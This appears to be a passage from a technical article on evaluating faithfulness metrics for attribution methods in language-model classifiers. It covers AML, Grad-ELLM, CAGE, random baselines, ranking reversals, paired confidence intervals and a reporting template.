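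Both searches have an advantage over LIME because they optimise the score that the table reports. They can also choose a new mask for every size and for each of the two measures, while LIME has to use one ranking throughout. The results therefore show that some masks score much better than LIME's, but not that LIME describes the model worse in other respects.

On Evidence Inference, parallel local search got the best sufficiency gap by finding words that made the classifier about 21 points more confident than the full document did. The methods could rank differently if the evaluator used the absolute difference instead.

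### A method trained for the score

AML, the amortised explainer of Barkan and colleagues, goes further in optimising what it is scored on. Besides setting the weights of its objective separately for each measure, they monitor that measure while they tune the explainer on an individual text, and they keep the best-scoring mask that appears along the way. They compared AML with eleven other methods on five models and four datasets. This is a selection of the results:

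| Method | Llama2, SST-2: gap | Llama2, SST-2: compr. | Mistral, emotions: gap | Mistral, emotions: compr. | BERT, SST-2: gap | BERT, SST-2: compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML, tuned on each text | 0.019 | 0.135 | 0.263 | 0.614 | −0.010 | 0.467 |
| AML, not tuned on each text | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.240 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.157 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.620 | 0.083 | 0.378 |
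| DeepLIFT | 0.159 | 0.033 | 0.629 | 0.367 | 0.289 | 0.118 |

Sequential integrated gradients varies one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. DeepLIFT compares the model's internal values on the text with those on an uninformative input.

The tuned version of AML won most comparisons, with exceptions such as comprehensiveness on Mistral in this table. On BERT, a beam search called Solvex, which also optimises the reported measure, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.517, ahead of AML's 0.467. Without tuning on each text, AML's 0.240 on BERT was below sequential integrated gradients, ordinary integrated gradients (0.334) and LIME (0.273). Most of AML's lead on BERT came from the tuning step, which uses the score.

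Keeping the best of several masks raises a score even if tuning doesn't improve the explainer. Suppose ten tuning steps produce ten masks whose comprehensiveness varies randomly, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will be about 0.077 above the average. A rival method that produces only one mask doesn't get this increase.

AML's wins show that it can quickly find masks that score well on a chosen measure. This is useful to someone who wants to optimize that measure, for instance by finding the shortest excerpt that preserves a label. To test whether the masks are good more generally, an evaluator could choose them by one measure and report another, or choose them with one replacement and score them with a different one. The other methods should get the same number of model runs, which they could use to choose among several masks of their own.

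The comparison also lacks random masks, so it doesn't show whether DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness of 0.033 on Llama2 is better than chance.

### Random scores on Llama and Mistral

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* does include random scores. It uses the corrected soft measures, which hide tokens in proportion to their scores after equalising how many tokens each method keeps. In the first version, from January 2026, the averages over the five tasks were as follows, with higher values better throughout:

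| Method | Llama: sufficiency | Llama: comprehensiveness | Mistral: sufficiency | Mistral: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Gradient length (saliency) | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Attention weights | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
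| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

On Llama, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, the paper's own. On Mistral, random scores came first on comprehensiveness by a clear margin. The January version attributes this to features of Mistral's design, including grouped-query attention, which it says make the model rely more evenly on the whole context. But Llama 3.1 also uses grouped-query attention. Alternatively, gaps scattered throughout a text may disrupt a model more than the loss of a few concentrated pieces of evidence. The measure would then partly favor scattered selections.

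The revised version no longer claims that Grad-ELLM leads on sufficiency and instead reports that no method dominates on that measure. For example, in its added results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, integrated gradients did best on IMDb and SST-2, gradient length on BoolQ and TellMeWhy, and attention weights on WikiBio. Attention weights had the best average, at 0.619. Random scores had the worst, at 0.510, and every other method averaged at least 0.590.

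Random attributions averaged 0.377 on comprehensiveness with the 70B model, beating integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient × input. Grad-ELLM had the highest average, 0.420, followed by attention weights at 0.416, though attention weights beat it on three of the five datasets. Without confidence intervals, a difference of 0.004 is too small to establish which is better.

Random scores fell from second place on the smaller Llama in the January version to last on the 70B model in the revision, at least on sufficiency. The cause is unclear because both the model's size and the procedure changed. For example, the January version averaged 3 random masks at each retaining probability, while the revision averages 15.

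Grad-ELLM also had an advantage in the revised version. It combines information from several of the model's layers, and the study tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept the number that worked best for each dataset and model. If the study chose that number using the same texts it reports results for, Grad-ELLM had five chances to score well on each dataset and model.

### Forty wins out of forty

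When a model reasons in several steps, the prompt affects its answer partly through sentences the model wrote earlier. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) address this with CAGE, which can be added to any method that scores earlier tokens or sentences.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes an intermediate step followed by an answer. A base method attributes the step 80% to P1 and 20% to P2. It attributes the answer 10% to P1, 30% to P2 and 60% to the step. The usual approach discards the 60% and ranks P2 first. CAGE passes it on to the prompt:

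P1: 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.58

P2: 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.42

P1 now ranks first. For longer outputs, the same calculation follows every path from the answer back to the prompt. If A is the matrix of direct scores, and each of its rows for generated tokens sums to 1, the total influence is A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. CAGE first sets negative scores to zero, so a sentence that counts against the answer gets the same direct score as one that has no effect.

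Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five base methods and tested them on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B with two tasks. In one, the prompt lists facts and the target output repeats some of them. The other, MorehopQA, has questions that require several steps of reasoning over a long text. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of importance and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell, using two versions of the score. Adding CAGE improved the base method's score in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. In a similar test of four models on arithmetic problems, it again improved the score in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

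Such a consistent result is good evidence that tracing influence through intermediate text helps on these tasks. It is weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments would provide, because the comparisons reuse the same prompts and models, and the two scores come from the same deletions. Some wins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better.

The comparisons only test each method with and without CAGE, so they don't show that CAGE beats other methods. On MorehopQA with Llama, CAGE improved the score of integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412, where lower is better. But context length probing, which hides sentences and measures the change in the model's predictions, scored 0.332 without CAGE. The choice of base method mattered more here than adding CAGE. Context length probing may have an advantage over gradient methods because it hides sentences by replacing them with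 end-of-text tokens, as the test does.

The "average gains of up to 40%" in the paper's abstract come from a different test. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured what share of the relevant sentences received a suitable amount of credit, defined as between 0.5/n and 1.5/n of the total credit for a problem with n relevant sentences. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure, with an average improvement of 40%.

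A method that gives every sentence equal credit can get the maximum score of 1 on this test. For example, if three relevant sentences alternate with two irrelevant ones, each of the five receives 20% of the credit. This is within the permitted range of 17% to 50%, so all three relevant sentences count as covered. The highest published average is 0.635, but equal credit would score 1 on every problem where the irrelevant sentences don't outnumber the relevant ones. CAGE may gain on this measure partly because it spreads credit more evenly.

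### How the order of two methods reverses

Two rankings of the words in "The plot was not good" can produce such a reversal. The probability of "negative" is again 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 for "not" alone, 0.10 for "good" alone and 0.50 with neither word. Method A ranks "not" first, "plot" second and "good" third. Method B ranks "good" first and "not" second.

For the last row of the table, a second model replaces hidden words with fluent substitutes, such as "never" for "not" and "bad" for "good". Suppose the classifier scores "The plot was never good" at 0.90 and "The plot was not bad" at 0.20.

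| Test | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap, one word | 0.40 | 0.80 | A |
| Sufficiency gap, two words | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| Comprehensiveness, two words | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, one word | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, one word, fluent substitutes | 0 | 0.70 | B |

Every row uses the same classifier and the same two rankings. Which ranking scores better reverses between the first two rows when the mask size changes, between the second and third when the measure changes, and between the last two when the removal method changes.

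The choice of target output can have the same effect when an evaluator averages over several texts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to its prediction for one review and 0.60 for another. Method A's masks lower the first to 0.90 and leave the second unchanged, for an average gap of 0.045. Method B's masks leave the first unchanged and lower the second to 0.50, for an average gap of 0.05, so A is slightly better. In log-odds, A's average gap is 1.20 and B's is 0.20, so B is much better, because the fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is much larger in log-odds than the fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

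Rankings reverse in similar ways in real comparisons. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* deleted top-ranked tokens from inputs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often the label changed. Value Zeroing had the best average score over three datasets, 0.286 against DeepLIFT's 0.266, but DeepLIFT scored higher on BoolQ, 0.296 against 0.249. DeepLIFT also did better when tokens were restored instead of deleted, averaging 0.142 against Value Zeroing's 0.150, where lower is better.

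How the classifier was trained can also change which method scores better. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues tested Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always determine the prediction. With ordinary training, its sufficiency gap was 11.9 points, better than LIME's 20.0. With training on masked text, it was 31.0, worse than LIME's 27.1.

The top-ranked method may change again if the evaluation also counts agreement with annotators, as it did between MaRC and Shapley values. Readers who use a published ranking should therefore look for the row whose measure, mask size, replacement and target match their intended use, and ignore the overall average.

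### Controls for a fair comparison

The evaluator should compare masks of equal size and report the results for several sizes separately. If the masks are soft, the expected share of tokens kept should be equal instead.

Comparing a method with random masks of the same size shows how much its choice of tokens helps. If the method selects phrases, some of the random masks should too, because removing a block of text can do more damage than removing scattered words. For measures that use the attribution scores themselves, giving every token the same score is another useful baseline, as the coverage test for CAGE shows.

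A search that optimises the measure directly shows how much an attribution method could improve. On BoolQ, integrated gradients scored 16.8 points on comprehensiveness and parallel local search scored 72.8, so 16.8 is a poor result even if it beats random masks. The score of the best mask found is only a lower limit on the highest possible score, unless the text is short enough to test every mask.

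*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* suggests that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit for probability-based deletion tests, because it measures the effect of zeroing each token. It does set this limit for single tokens but not for larger masks, as the example of "dull" and "boring" shows, so a search over whole masks is a better reference.

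Comparisons should also give each method equal compute, or at least report how much each one used. In the same study, explaining one IMDb review on Llama took 0.31 seconds with attention weights, 0.32 with Grad-ELLM, 6.45 with integrated gradients and 45.20 with Value Zeroing. Attention weights can't make use of extra time, so Value Zeroing should be compared with a search that runs for 45 seconds. A user who needs an explanation within half a second should compare only methods that fast.

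Since all methods explain the same texts, the evaluator should calculate the difference between two methods' scores on each text and put a confidence interval around the average difference. Suppose two methods are scored on 500 texts, each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.95 because some texts are easier for both. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval of ±0.025 for the average difference. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.063, which gives ±0.006. A lead of 0.01 would therefore be distinguishable from zero only with the paired interval. The standard deviations that Walker and Ewetz print beside their averages describe how much scores vary across prompts, so they can't be used to tell whether a small lead is real.

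When scores aren't normally distributed, the evaluator can compute the interval with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws a random set of texts from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hase and colleagues resampled both texts and training seeds 100,000 times.

Which seeds to vary depends on the claim. To show that one method is better for BERT classifiers in general, evaluators need to test it on several classifiers trained with different seeds. If the aim is to explain one deployed model, they don't need to retrain it, but they still have to rerun any random steps in the explanation or the test with different seeds. These include LIME's sampling, the initialization of a learned explainer and the random masks in a soft measure. Evaluators should also avoid models trained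 to inflate these scores.

### A reporting template

The template below starts from items on Sarpong and Commey's checklist of July 2026, such as the exact target output and the grouping of tokens, and adds what a mask needs. The right-hand column fills it in for {dull, boring}, assuming that the evaluator hid words with mask tokens and ran the classifier on every possible mask:

| Item | Running example |
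|---|---|
| Model and target output | Two-label review classifier, probability of "negative" |
| Text and unit | "The plot was dull and boring", six words |
| Replacement | One mask token per hidden word |
| Output with everything kept, f(N), and with everything hidden, f(∅) | 0.95 and 0.50 |
| How the mask was chosen | Smallest hard mask with no sufficiency gap |
| Selected tokens and size | {dull, boring}, two of six words, in two spans |
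| Sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness | 0 and 0.45 |
| Average of random masks of the same size | 0.21 and 0.06, over all 15 pairs |
| Best mask of the same size | The same mask, from exhaustive search |
| Redundancy | Either adjective alone gives 0.90, and removing either alone costs 0.05 |
| Compute | 64 model runs |
| Random variation | None, because the classifier is deterministic and the search tested every mask |
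| Second removal method | Not tested |

To compare two methods, the evaluator fills in the template for each. The evaluator also reports the number of texts tested and how they were chosen, the average paired difference with its interval, and any tuned settings and the data used to tune them. The last row matters even when the entry is "not tested", because the 0.45 here might include some effect of the mask tokens themselves.
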